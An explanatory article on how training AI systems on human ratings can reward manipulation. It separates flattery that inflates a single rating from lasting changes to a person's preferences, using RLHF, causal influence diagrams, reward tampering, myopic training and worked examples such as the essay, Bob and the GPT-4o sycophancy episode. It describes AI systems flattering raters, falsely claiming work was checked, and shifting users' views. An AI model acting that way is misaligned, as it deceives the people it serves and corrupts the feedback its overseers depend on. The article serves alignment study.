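# Manipulating the momentary rating versus changing a person's lasting preferences

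## Ratings, preferences and how far ahead training looks

Developers train many AI systems on human judgments. People rate a chatbot's answers, or click on some of the videos a recommender offers and scroll past the rest, and training adjusts the system to produce more of what scored well. Developers want the score to reflect how good each output was, but the output also affects the person giving the score. A flattering answer can get a higher rating than the same reader would give it the next morning. A long run of answers or videos can also change what a person wants, so that they come to like things they would once have rated poorly. Both effects can raise a system's score, and both can be called manipulation, but training rewards them under different conditions. A change to training that removes the incentive for one can therefore leave the incentive for the other in place.

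### From a rating to a reward

The best-known way to train a language model on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives a number, called the *reward*, and training makes the actions that brought high rewards more likely. The *evaluator* is the person whose rating serves as the training signal, whether a paid annotator or an ordinary user.

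Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the method in three steps. Developers first take a model that only continues text and teach it to answer questions. They then collect human preferences between answers and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. Finally, the language model answers a large set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards those that scored well.

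The human part of this is small and simple. An annotator sees a prompt x and two candidate answers, y₁ and y₂, and picks one. The common statistical model of such choices, according to *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a hidden score r and supposes that

P(annotator picks y₁) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁))).

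If the two scores are equal, the annotator is equally likely to pick either answer. If y₁ scores one point higher, the annotator picks it about 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. Training the reward model means finding the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable. The formula treats an answer that was better the same as one that only seemed better to someone who had just read it. If annotators tend to pick the answer that flatters them, the reward model will give flattering answers higher scores.

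The final step then maximizes the average of

r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the language model in training, π₀ is the model it started from, and KL measures how far the two differ in the answers they are likely to give. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. This penalty limits every departure from the old behavior, useful or not, so it slows a drift into flattery without singling it out.

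Companies can also use feedback from the public. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, give several reasons companies would want to: a thumbs-up costs nothing to collect, it measures the satisfaction that keeps people on the platform, and it lets a model adapt to different users. They also point out that a user's messages reveal a good deal about the user, whereas a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it and so can only learn tricks that work on annotators on average.

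In April 2025, OpenAI added a signal of this sort, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, to an update of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it aimed to please users, sometimes by validating their doubts or fueling their anger. The company began withdrawing the update within days. In its early assessment, the new signal had probably amplified the problem, but the update combined several changes, so it is unclear from this episode how much of the flattery came from that signal alone.

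This kind of training no longer relies only on human ratings. Lambert describes RLHF as one of several components, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. A model can't score better on those tasks by improving a rater's mood. The concern here is the large remainder, including tone, advice and most of what people call helpfulness, where the only available measure is somebody's opinion.

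A recommender system gets its reward more directly, by counting a click or other sign of engagement as the reward for showing a person an item. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use a variable θ for the person's *cognitive state*, which covers everything in a person that affects an evaluation, including preferences, beliefs and mood. Each click depends on θ at that moment, so the same person can click a video on Friday and ignore it on Monday. If earlier recommendations helped change θ in between, the system has influenced the reward for its later choices. RLHF has a similar problem. Annotators compare answers in retrospect, as Carroll and colleagues note, so they judge each answer in whatever state reading it has left them.

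### How many later rewards count

A reinforcement learner need not aim only at the next reward. Developers can train it to maximize a sum,

r(1) + r(2) + … + r(H),

and the number of steps H is the *horizon*. Many systems also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, so that a click next week counts for less than a click now. With H = 1 the sum has a single term. This is *myopic training*: only the immediate reward counts, and whatever an action does to later rewards makes no difference to its score.

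What counts as a step depends on the system. For a recommender, it is usually one recommendation. A language model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens, and each token could count as a step, but RLHF normally gives a single reward to the complete answer. Lambert therefore describes the usual setup as a one-step problem. The next prompt comes from a dataset and does not depend on what the model has just written. If nothing in training connects today's answer to tomorrow's prompt or rating, an answer gets no extra reward for preparing the person to give better ratings tomorrow. Developers can lengthen the horizon, for instance by adding up reward over a conversation of many turns.

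The horizon is a property of the training objective. It doesn't limit how long an output's effects last or the model's ability to write about the future. A myopically trained assistant can give career advice that shapes someone's next ten years, but training doesn't reward or penalize it for what happens in those years.

A short horizon can also do harm. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait. A misleading headline gets the click, but the user is disappointed and trusts later recommendations less, so those recommendations do worse. With a horizon of one, clickbait is always the best choice, while a system with a longer horizon can take the lost trust into account and avoid clickbait. Carroll and colleagues report that this was among YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. In its first statement about the GPT-4o update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI similarly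 said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. The natural remedy is to count later feedback as well, but that can also make it worthwhile for the system to change the person who will give that feedback.

### Three replies to a draft

Suppose a person asks an assistant whether their essay draft is any good. The draft is decent, but the second half repeats the first.

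The assistant might give a *plain reply*, saying that the second half of the essay repeats the first and that the essay would be stronger at half the length. The writer is a little deflated but sees the point, and rates the reply accordingly.

Or it might give a *flattering reply*, which calls the essay striking and doesn't mention the repetition. The writer is delighted and gives a high rating. By the next day the delight has gone, and the writer still wants a reader to tell them what is wrong with the draft. This is a *rating shift*, a change in an output's score caused by the output's effect on the evaluator's judgment at the moment of rating.

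A *preference-changing reply* tells the writer that the mistake is wanting criticism, that good writers trust their first drafts, and that readers who hunt for faults have missed the point. One such reply may have little effect, and its own rating need not be especially high. Over many drafts, though, replies like this could teach the writer to want easy praise and to rate anything else lower. That would be a *preference change*, which is a change in what a person wants that outlasts the interaction and affects later choices and ratings.

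A rating shift affects only the rating of the reply that caused it, while a preference change also affects how the writer rates replies about other drafts and makes choices that involve no assistant, such as which friend gets to read the next essay. A rough test is to ask the writer a week later to rate the same reply again and to choose between frank and gushing comments on something new. If the rating falls back and the choice is what it would have been before the first reply, the effect was a rating shift that has faded.

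People's tastes change on their own, so the comparison needs a baseline. Carroll and colleagues measure influence against the path that a person's cognitive state would have taken if the system had done nothing. Their definition of influence covers more than preference change, because θ also includes beliefs and moods. The flattering reply might leave the writer convinced for months that the essay is finished. That would be a lasting change in a belief rather than a preference, since the writer still wants a good essay but wrongly thinks this one is good.

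Neither definition requires harm. The plain reply might raise its rating by explaining the problem so clearly that the writer comes to see it, and a good teacher changes what students want from their readers. Carroll and colleagues mention educational assistants and therapy chatbots as systems that people may use mainly for their influence.

Whether an effect on the evaluator earns the system reward depends on which ratings training counts and over what horizon, while whether the effect lasts depends on the person. A flattering reply is rewarded at once, under any horizon, even if the writer is back to normal by the evening. If training adds up ratings over many drafts, a reply that teaches the writer to love easy praise can also increase the total reward, because the writer will give high scores later (the section "When changing lasting preferences pays" quantifies this). If training is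 myopic, those later scores don't count and the change in preferences earns nothing.

A system that flatters a writer only to get a high rating on each draft could still change the writer's taste by getting them used to praise. The change is then a *side effect*, which the system causes but isn't rewarded for causing. For the writer, this may be no different from a change that training rewarded. But it is a very different problem for whoever has to fix the training, because the system has no incentive to change the writer's taste, so there is none to remove.

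### Where the distinction comes from

The worry about lasting change became widely known through recommender systems. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that a system built to maximize clicks can learn what a user likes to click on and supply it. It can also change the user into someone whose clicks are easier to predict. He suggested that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the system might push users toward extremism, and he attributed large political consequences to such changes in users.

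A recommender trained to count later clicks can gain by making its users more predictable, if it is able to find a strategy for doing so. One trained only on the next click is not rewarded for giving up a click now to make the user more predictable later. It is harder to tell whether deployed systems have changed users' preferences in this way. Changing what a person wants is difficult, and the gain in predictability could easily be small compared with the gain from showing people what they already like. Some apparent cases are not preference changes, since someone who discovers a new channel and then watches all of it may have had the same tastes all along.

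Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, apply the argument to assistants. In their example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. In one version, the developers have trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging her to keep to her plan. Alice ends up eating badly and is content. Her later ratings are sincere, so asking her whether she is happy with the assistant would not reveal the problem.

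A second line of work supplied the vocabulary. Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways a system can obtain reward without doing the task. It may exploit a mistake in the process that computes the reward, or it may modify the process. Following earlier authors, they call the first *reward gaming* and the second *reward tampering*. In their toy example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid, and its designers want diamonds in the goal area. If the reward function wrongly rewards rocks, an agent that delivers rocks is gaming it. The grid also contains tiles that set the rewards for rocks and diamonds, and an agent that steps on a tile to change those rewards is tampering.

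One proposed remedy for gaming is to have the user keep giving feedback while the agent learns, so that the user can correct a faulty reward function as soon as the agent starts to exploit it. Everitt and Hutter worry that the agent may then influence the feedback. It could stop the user from giving any, or manipulate the user into giving feedback that raises the agent's reward without serving the user. They call this *feedback tampering*, which covers any influence on how human feedback trains or updates the reward.

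Williams and colleagues considered the term "tampering" for their own experiments, in which chatbots learned to deceive and manipulate simulated users, but decided against it. They explain in a note on terminology that "tampering" fits deeper and longer-lasting manipulation, such as changing a user's preferences or values. They chose *feedback gaming*, which means exploiting weaknesses in how people give feedback without altering their underlying preferences, because that seemed to be what their chatbots were doing. On this usage, the flattering reply games the writer's feedback, and the preference-changing reply tampers with it if the later ratings count in training.

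The distinction between the two terms is not firm, and Williams and colleagues concede that one could also describe their cases mathematically as tampering. The classification depends on what belongs to the process that computes the reward. If the writer's mood is part of that process, flattery modifies it, though only for an hour. If the process consists of the writer's settled standards, flattery leaves it unchanged and exploits a weakness in how the writer applies them. Everitt and Hutter's definition also sets no minimum duration, so manipulating a user for one minute, just long enough to get the wrong feedback, still counts as tampering. Calling something tampering therefore does not establish that anyone's preferences have changed.

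## Why influencing a rating takes only one step

A writer who asks an assistant about an essay draft reads the reply before rating it, so the reply can affect the person giving the rating. This is why flattery can be rewarded even when training optimizes reward only one step ahead. Researchers make the argument precise with *causal influence diagrams*, which are graphs of a system's decisions, its rewards and the variables that connect them.

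### Nodes, arrows and paths

Each node in a causal influence diagram represents something that can turn out in more than one way. Everitt and Hutter use three kinds. A square *decision node* represents a choice the system makes, such as which reply to give. A diamond-shaped *utility node* represents a quantity the system is trained to maximize, such as a rating. If there are several, it is trained to maximize their expected sum. A round *chance node* represents anything else that matters, such as the writer's mood.

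An arrow from one node to another means the first can directly affect the second. An arrow into a decision node instead shows what information the system has when it chooses. The arrows never form a loop, so anything that changes over time needs a separate node for each moment. For example, the writer's mood before reading and the writer's mood while rating are separate nodes.

A diagram of the essay assistant would include this chain:

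draft → reply → mood while rating → rating

A route like this one, in which every arrow points forward, is a *directed path*. A second arrow could run directly from the reply to the rating, to represent what the writer would think of the advice regardless of mood.

The writer's mood before opening the assistant also affects the rating, but the reply comes too late to change it. The reply may affect what the writer tells a friend over dinner, but by then the writer has already given the rating. Of these three nodes, only the writer's mood while rating can be changed by the reply and also affects the rating, so it is the only one the assistant could use to get a better score.

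### When influence is a means to reward

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, turned this idea into a definition and a theorem. An *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X is an incentive to influence X because influencing it is a way to obtain reward. To define it formally, they compare two averages. The incentive exists if, for every optimal way of choosing, there is some alternative choice d for which

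E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U].

U is the total reward when the system makes its best choice. X_d is the value X would have taken if the system had chosen d instead. U(X_d) is the total reward if the system makes its best choice but X has the value X_d. Both averages are conditional on the information the system had when it chose.

Suppose flattery is the assistant's best choice and d is the plain reply. In the mixed scenario, the writer reads the flattering reply but rates it in the mood that the plain reply would have produced. If the average rating would differ from the one flattery normally gets, then flattery earned its score partly through the writer's mood. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe the same test in *Incentives from a causal perspective*. They give the system two copies of its decision, one that acts on the world only through X and another that has all the remaining effects. There is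 an incentive on X if the first copy affects the reward.

Checking this inequality directly requires knowing how strongly every variable depends on the others, but the theorem uses only the diagram's arrows. A diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. "Admits" means that the incentive exists for at least one set of numerical relationships that fits the diagram.

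The incentive requires a path from the decision to X and a path from X to the reward. If the first is missing, X takes the same value whatever the system chooses, so the mixed scenario is identical to the real one. If the second is missing, changing X doesn't change the reward.

For the other direction, *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, gives an example. Every variable is 0 or 1. Each variable on the path copies the one before it, and all the others stay at 0. The reward then equals the decision, so the best choice is 1, which earns 1. If X instead takes the value it would have had under the choice 0, the variables after it copy that 0, and the reward falls from 1 to 0. In this example, the system gets its reward by controlling X.

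### Posts, opinions and clicks

Everitt and colleagues apply the theorem to a recommender that picks posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. The main chain in their diagram is

original opinions → model of opinions → posts → influenced opinions → clicks.

The recommender can't observe the user's original opinions, so it has to rely on a model of them. Two more arrows show that people click on some posts more than others and that their earlier opinions shape their later ones.

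Apart from the clicks, the influenced opinions are the only variable between the posts and the reward, so the diagram admits an incentive to influence them. It admits no such incentive for the original opinions. The recommender might get more clicks from a user who had started with different views, but no post can change what the user thought before seeing it.

In a simplified version of the example, the recommender chooses between political and apolitical posts. Suppose political posts get more clicks. Under the definition, we compare that number with the clicks the same political posts would get if the user held the opinions that apolitical posts would have produced. If the second number is lower, some of the political posts' reward came from changing the user's opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest that posts that stir strong emotions could earn reward this way, by making the user's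 clicks easier to predict.

We can't tell from this diagram whether the influence takes one step or many. The influenced opinions might last for a minute or for years. In the version by Carey and colleagues, the recommender maximizes clicks "over some time window", and the single decision node can represent choosing a whole strategy for that period. The path through the user's opinions then includes slow changes over hundreds of posts, and the diagram doesn't show which of those posts the incentive belongs to. The diagram has to show time explicitly to isolate one step.

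### A reward function that the agent can change

Everitt and Hutter's gridworld of rocks and diamonds has explicit time steps. At each time step t, the agent receives

R_t = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area).

Each Θ is a setting of either +1 or −1 that flips when the agent steps on its tile. The settings start out wrong, with +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. Another tile represents the user, and visiting it corrects both settings.

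The grid contains one diamond and two rocks. If the agent leaves the settings alone, it can earn at most 2 per time step, by delivering both rocks. After a visit to the user, it can earn at most 1, by delivering only the diamond, which is what the designers want. But if it avoids the user and flips the diamond setting, all three objects add to its reward and it can earn 3. Given enough time, an agent that maximizes its total reward will do this.

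The corresponding causal influence diagram covers three time steps and two actions, A1 and A2. Each time step has a state S (where everything is), a reward function Θ (the current settings) and a reward R that depends on both. The first action can affect the next state, S2, and the next reward function, Θ2. Everitt and Hutter want the agent to earn reward by moving diamonds, which changes the state. They highlight the path A1 → Θ2 → R2, on which the action instead changes the function that computes the reward. Θ2 also affects the next reward function, Θ3, and through it the last reward, R3.

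When the reward is a person's rating, S2 corresponds to the reply the person is rating, Θ2 to their state when they rate it, and Θ3 to their state when they rate the next reply.

### What remains when only the next reward counts

Everitt and Hutter let the agent add up rewards over the whole episode. They don't consider a horizon of one, but that case is easy to work out from their diagram. R1 comes before the first action, so R2 is the first reward that A1 can change. Myopic training of A1 counts only R2, so R3 can be deleted. The second action then affects no reward that counts, so it can be deleted too. The remaining diagram has a single decision, and the theorem applies to it directly.

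| Path from the first action | With a human evaluator | Counts if training adds R2 and R3 | Counts if training uses only R2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 → S2 → R2 | A better reply gets a better rating | Yes | Yes |
| A1 → Θ2 → R2 | A reply sways the rating of that same reply | Yes | Yes |
| A1 → S2 → S3 → R3 | A reply improves what comes after it | Yes | No |
| A1 → Θ2 → Θ3 → R3 | A reply changes how the person rates later replies | Yes | No |

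In the shortened diagram, Θ2 still lies on a path from the action to a reward, so the diagram admits an incentive to influence it. Θ3 is no longer on such a path, so the theorem rules out an incentive to influence it. Shortening the horizon therefore removes the reward for shaping how a person will judge future replies, but not for swaying how they judge the current one.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proved a matching result for their training method, which optimizes only the immediate reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the agent an incentive to control all later states and rewards. Their method removes those incentives but leaves the incentive to control the immediate reward, and they point out that the agent can still gain by making a human rater think an action will turn out well. They distinguish *single-step reward hacking*, in which one undesired action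 gets a high reward, from *multi-step reward hacking*, which takes at least two steps that would not be enough individually. They class sycophancy in individual replies as single-step and state that their method cannot solve it.

In the gridworld, an agent can tamper within a single step, but doing so is rarely worthwhile. The goal area is empty at the start, so flipping a setting doesn't change the next reward, and an agent with a horizon of one has no reason to do it. But when the diamond is already in the goal area, the rocks are not, and the agent is next to the diamond tile, its next reward is −1 if it stays where it is and +1 if it steps onto the tile. An agent with a horizon of one therefore has an incentive to tamper only in some situations, and in this gridworld it usually takes several moves to set one up.

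Influencing a rating takes only one step because the output being rated can itself affect the person rating it. Ward, Everitt and colleagues in the Causal Incentives Working Group, a research collaboration, give the example of reading a post before deciding whether to "like" it. If the post makes the reader more emotional, the reader may be more likely to respond. They think the effect is stronger over longer interactions, but that the incentive to influence the person exists even in a single time step.

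The final stage of RLHF differs slightly because the answers are scored by a reward model, which has no mood to change. But the reward model was trained on judgments that annotators made after reading answers, so the language model still earns reward for answers that would sway such a reader, even though no person reads them at that stage.

A second way to raise a rating in one step is to distort the information the evaluator judges, without changing the evaluator's standards. In another version of the gridworld, the reward function's only input is what the agent sees, and the agent can add fake diamonds to its own view. Everitt and Hutter compare this to taping little pictures to a camera lens. The action changes that input, which determines R2, so this path also remains when R3 is removed. An assistant does something similar if it falsely tells the writer that it has checked every quotation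 in the essay. The writer then has a false belief about how well the reply meets their unchanged standards.

### A step is not a length of time

Whether a system can influence its reward depends more on the order of events than on how long they take. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) considers a system that answers questions and is rewarded for being correct. Somebody asks it what a stock will cost in a week. The system gives one answer and receives one reward, but people can trade on the answer before the week is over. Similarly, a respected system that predicts a company's bankruptcy could cause it by frightening investors. The answer affects the world, and the world determines whether the answer was correct, so there is a path from the decision to the reward even though the system is trained on only one reward.

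An assistant could raise its rating by changing a person's lasting preferences even when the horizon is one, meaning it gives one output and receives one rating. Suppose a writer asks for a month-long course of writing exercises and rates it at the end. The course can change the writer's taste during the month, and that taste then affects the rating. A course that taught the writer to love easy praise, and then supplied plenty of it, could earn a higher rating.

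Myopic training removes the incentive to change a person's preferences only when the benefit would come in later ratings. If the preferences change before the one rating that counts, training can still reward that change. In ordinary chat, the person usually rates a reply within moments, which is enough time for the reply to influence the rating but little time for it to change what the person wants in a lasting way.

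### What a path leaves open

An arrow means that one variable can depend on another, though the actual dependence may be zero. Everitt and Hutter therefore hold that a diagram can show that an incentive is absent, but not that one is present. They mention an exception to their own tampering result. If the reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state, the agent gains nothing by changing it. Similarly, an agent would gain nothing by trying to influence a person who gives every reply five stars, or an annotator who checks sums against an answer key and ignores the reply's tone, even though one could draw a path from reply to evaluator to rating in both cases.

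Exactly zero dependence is probably rare among human raters, but the incentive can still be small. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't help compare the strength of different incentives. The diagram is the same for a reply that flatters the writer shamelessly and one that opens with "good question". It can't show whether flattery earns a higher rating than good advice, or how much a longer horizon would add. Answering those questions requires numbers, which the formal models in "When changing lasting preferences pays" supply.

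The definition also assumes a system that makes the best possible choice, and training may not produce one. Everitt and Hutter expect these incentives to matter mainly for systems capable enough to act on them, although they add that competence often comes before comprehension. One-step influence requires only modest competence, because a language model just has to produce a flattering answer now and then. If that answer scores well, training makes similar answers more likely, without the model needing to plan or understand the person. Learning to change someone's taste to raise later ratings is harder, because training has to connect an early reply with scores that arrive many steps later.

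Finally, a system can affect a variable even when it has no incentive to. Carey and colleagues originally wrote of "control incentives". Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, criticized the idea that removing such an incentive would protect a user's opinions. In reply, the team behind the theorem agreed that a system may still influence a variable as a side effect of pursuing its objective, and explained that they had added "instrumental" to the name partly to distinguish incentives from such side effects. Armstrong thought the danger was greater, because if a variable is closely related to something that does earn reward, the system can learn to behave as though it were manipulating that variable on purpose.

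Side effects are still possible after deleting R3, because the arrow from Θ2 to Θ3 remains. If the replies that please the writer most today also gradually lead the writer to want praise, a system trained only on today's rating will give the same replies as one trained to change the writer's taste.

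## When changing lasting preferences pays

A reply that changes a writer's taste may get a low rating today, so training favors it only if later ratings make up for the loss. The time horizon this requires depends on the size of the loss and of the later gains.

### The three replies with numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. A writer brings one draft to each session and rates the assistant's reply out of ten. The first draft is the one whose second half repeats its first half, and the assistant can give it the plain, the flattering or the preference-changing reply. The later drafts are all good, and the assistant gives each a plain reply, saying that it is good and little else. A writer who wants a critical reader finds these replies rather thin and rates them 6, while one who has learned to love easy praise rates them 8.

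The plain first reply gets a 6. The flattering one gets an 8, but its effect is gone by the next session. The preference-changing reply gets only a 5, because the writer asked about the draft and the reply lectured them on trusting first drafts. But the writer gives every later reply an 8. A single reply would rarely change someone's preferences this much, so in this example it represents a longer campaign.

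| First reply | First session | Each later session | Total at horizon 1 | Total at horizon 2 | Total at horizon 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Flattering | 8 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 20 |
| Preference-changing | 5 | 8 | 5 | 13 | 21 |

Under myopic training, the preference-changing reply scores lowest of the three. At a horizon of two sessions it scores higher than the plain reply but lower than the flattering one, and at three it scores highest. Over H sessions, the flattering reply totals 6H + 2 and the preference-changing reply totals 8H − 3, so the latter's lead grows by 2 with each session after the third.

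The new taste also has to last. If it wears off after the second session, the preference-changing reply's ratings total 5 + 8 + 6 = 19 over three sessions, and flattery again scores higher. Discounting later ratings has a similar effect to a short horizon. If the sessions never end and each rating counts for a fraction γ of the one before, changing the writer's taste beats flattery only when γ is above 0.6.

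In the comparison so far, the assistant can flatter only once. If it instead flatters the unchanged writer in every session, it gets 8 each time, or 8H in total. The preference-changing reply can beat that only if the changed writer rates some replies above 8. If the changed writer gave flattery a 9, for example, the total would be 9H − 4, which exceeds 8H from the fifth session on. A lasting change is therefore worthwhile only if the horizon is long enough and the changed person yields more reward than the system could get from the unchanged person by using every short-lived trick that works.

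### A model of an evaluator who changes

Researchers usually write a reinforcement learning problem as a *Markov decision process* (MDP). It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a single reward function that scores each step. Carroll and colleagues extend this to a *Dynamic Reward MDP*, which has five parts:

⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

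S is the set of states and A the set of actions, as before. Θ is the set of cognitive states the person could be in. The transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability that action a, taken when the world is in state s and the person in state θ, leads to s′ and θ′. A single action can therefore change both the world and the person. Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function R_θ.

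Each of these reward functions can score any action, including one that happens while the person is in a different state. A sober person can judge a bartender who would serve them a sixth drink, and may judge differently after five drinks. So the five parts don't determine what the system should maximize until somebody chooses which θ scores each step.

A recommender that adds up clicks makes this choice implicitly, because each click comes from the person as they are at that moment. Carroll and colleagues call the resulting objective *real-time reward*:

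U_RT = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed over t = 0 to H − 1.

In the main example, a system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. Showing him the content makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step. Doing nothing returns him to his original state, or leaves him there. Bob scores the system's actions as follows.

| Action | Score from unaffected Bob | Score from influenced Bob |
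|---|---|---|
| Show conspiracy content | −100 | +100 |
| Do nothing | +10 | −100 |

With a horizon of one step, showing the content earns −100 and doing nothing earns 10. With a horizon of two, showing it twice earns −100 + 100 = 0, and doing nothing earns 20. With a horizon of three, the totals are 100 and 30. Over H steps they are 100H − 200 and 10H, so influence earns more than doing nothing at every horizon above two. The first exposure earns 110 less than doing nothing and each later one earns 90 more, so it takes two later exposures to make up the difference.

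The example shows how a change that carries over to the next score can earn reward. But Bob's new state lasts only as long as the system keeps renewing it, so it is easier to reverse than a permanent change in tastes.

### Higher scores without a better outcome

The two versions of Bob disagree about the best policy. Unaffected Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, while influenced Bob wants it to always show them. Carroll and colleagues call a problem *normatively ambiguous* when no policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach.

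A second example uses the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She scores the nudge at −100 while tired and +100 once energized. Many people would approve of nudging Diana but object to converting Bob, yet the mathematics is identical, so it can't distinguish the two cases. A positive total shows only that training would reward the influence.

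The changed person doesn't have to approve of the change. In another example from the paper, the original person gives 5 for being left alone and 0 for being influenced, while the changed person gives 25 for being left alone and 20 for being influenced. Both would rather be left alone. But over two steps, leaving the person alone throughout scores 5 + 5 = 10, while influencing them once and then leaving them alone scores 0 + 25 = 25. Influencing them gives the higher total because the changed person rates both options higher.

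One could object that unaffected Bob's −100 is too mild. If he dreads spending years as a conspiracy theorist, his score should fall as the number of years grows, which could cancel the gain. Carroll and colleagues reply that influenced Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and neither version would have a reason to stop. They also doubt that scores from different versions of a person are on a common scale. These doubts count against treating the total as a measure of Bob's welfare, but training still adds up the scores it receives. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the same point about preference satisfaction generally, arguing that it cannot distinguish systems that respect people from systems that shape what people want.

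### Scoring before or after exposure

Real-time reward scores the first piece of conspiracy content by the preferences Bob had before it affected him. Influence therefore needs a longer horizon here, because the system gets one terrible score before it can get good ones.

Bob could instead give his scores at the end, looking back on everything the system did, which Carroll and colleagues call *final reward*. Even with a horizon of one, the system then shows him the content, because he becomes a conspiracy theorist and scores what just happened at +100, while doing nothing would have earned 10. A third possibility is *initial reward*, where Bob as he was at the start scores every step.

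| Who scores each step | Horizon 1: influence / nothing | Horizon 2: influence / nothing | Horizon 3: influence / nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is just before the step | −100 / 10 | 0 / 20 | 100 / 30 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 100 / 10 | 200 / 20 | 300 / 30 |
| Bob as he was at the start, unaffected | −100 / 10 | −200 / 20 | −300 / 30 |

An appendix to the paper lists Bob's case among those where influence is optimal at every horizon. With these numbers, that is true for final reward but not for real-time reward.

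Carroll and colleagues liken RLHF for language models to final reward, because annotators compare answers after reading them. In this interpretation, each token is a step that can slightly shift the annotator's cognitive state, and the annotator scores the whole answer from their state at the end. It also assumes that the annotator returns to a common starting state before reading the next answer. Carroll and colleagues admit that this stretches the idea of preference change. If the whole answer counts as one step instead, the same training is myopic, and the score may reflect the annotator's state before or after reading, depending on how one models the feedback.

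For flattery, it is more natural to model the rating as given after the person reads the reply, which matches the path from reply to mood to rating in the causal diagram. When two systems both have a horizon of one, influencing the person can raise the score of only the one that is scored after the influence takes effect.

However, scoring afterwards doesn't reward a change for lasting. At a horizon of one, Bob only has to be a conspiracy theorist at the moment he gives his score. Training rewards content that convinces him for five minutes as much as content that convinces him for life, if he gives both the same score. Any change that remains the next day is a side effect. Both count as influence in Bob's example, but the five-minute change is a rating shift and the lifelong one is a preference change.

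Initial reward looks safer because training never rewards the system for converting Bob if he starts out unaffected. But if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy is to keep him one, and to convert him again if he recovers. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*.

Initial reward can also lead a system to change the preferences it was supposed to serve. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would come to hate being one. A system that maximizes his initial scores encourages him to become a poet and keeps him at it, even though his later self would score each step at −10. The system gets no reward for the change in Derek's preferences, which is a side effect of granting his original wish.

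### What a longer horizon makes possible and profitable

Carroll and colleagues identify three ways in which the horizon affects influence. The simplest is that it limits what a system can learn to do. Some influence takes many steps, such as teaching someone a difficult idea or gradually wearing down a preference. If the influence takes N steps, a system trained on shorter episodes never completes it, and so never receives the reward that would follow.

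A longer horizon also gives the benefits of influence more time to outweigh its drawbacks, as with Bob. A more realistic case uses a version of the cooking game Overcooked, in which a person and a robot make soup together. A completed dish is worth 25 points. The person also gets up to one extra point, for enjoyment, for each onion they put in a pot or plate they deliver. Doing a job makes them like it more. Each onion moves their taste halfway towards caring only about onions, and each plate moves it halfway back towards plates.

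Every dish needs three onions and one plate, so a person who cares only about onions can get three extra points per dish, while a person who cares only about plates can get one. If the person starts out caring only about plates, a robot that maximizes real-time reward has an incentive to block the plates until the person gives up and starts on the onions. Carroll and colleagues describe this scenario but did not test it. Their numbers allow a rough estimate of how long the game must last for blocking to increase the robot's total reward. If the team makes one fewer dish because of the blocking, the robot loses about 26 points and gains at most 2 for each later dish. It needs at least 13 more dishes to make up the loss, so in a short game it would do better to let the person carry plates.

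### When a long horizon guarantees influence

Carroll and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a long enough horizon always makes influence worthwhile. Their theorem applies to a finite Dynamic Reward MDP with two cognitive states, an original one (θ_A) and a changed one (θ_B). Each action has one definite result. The person starts in θ_A and moves to θ_B only if the system takes a particular influence action in a state it can reach. After that, the person can never move back.

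The theorem compares long-run averages. Let

r̄(π, s, θ) = the limit, as h grows without bound, of (1/h) × (the real-time reward over h steps),

where the system follows policy π starting from world state s and cognitive state θ. Let s₀ be the starting state of the world and s_B its state just after the influence action. Suppose that for some policy π and some positive number ε,

r̄(π, s_B, θ_B) − max r̄(π_A, s₀, θ_A) > ε,

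where the maximum is over all policies π_A that never change the person. Then for every sufficiently large horizon H, every policy that maximizes real-time reward influences the person.

If the system can get more reward per step in the long run from the changed person than the most it could get from the unchanged one, then with enough steps it is always best to make the change. The proof constructs a policy that gets to the influence action as quickly as possible and then follows π. Getting there may lose a great deal of reward, but that loss is fixed. The advantage afterwards grows with every step, so it eventually exceeds the loss.

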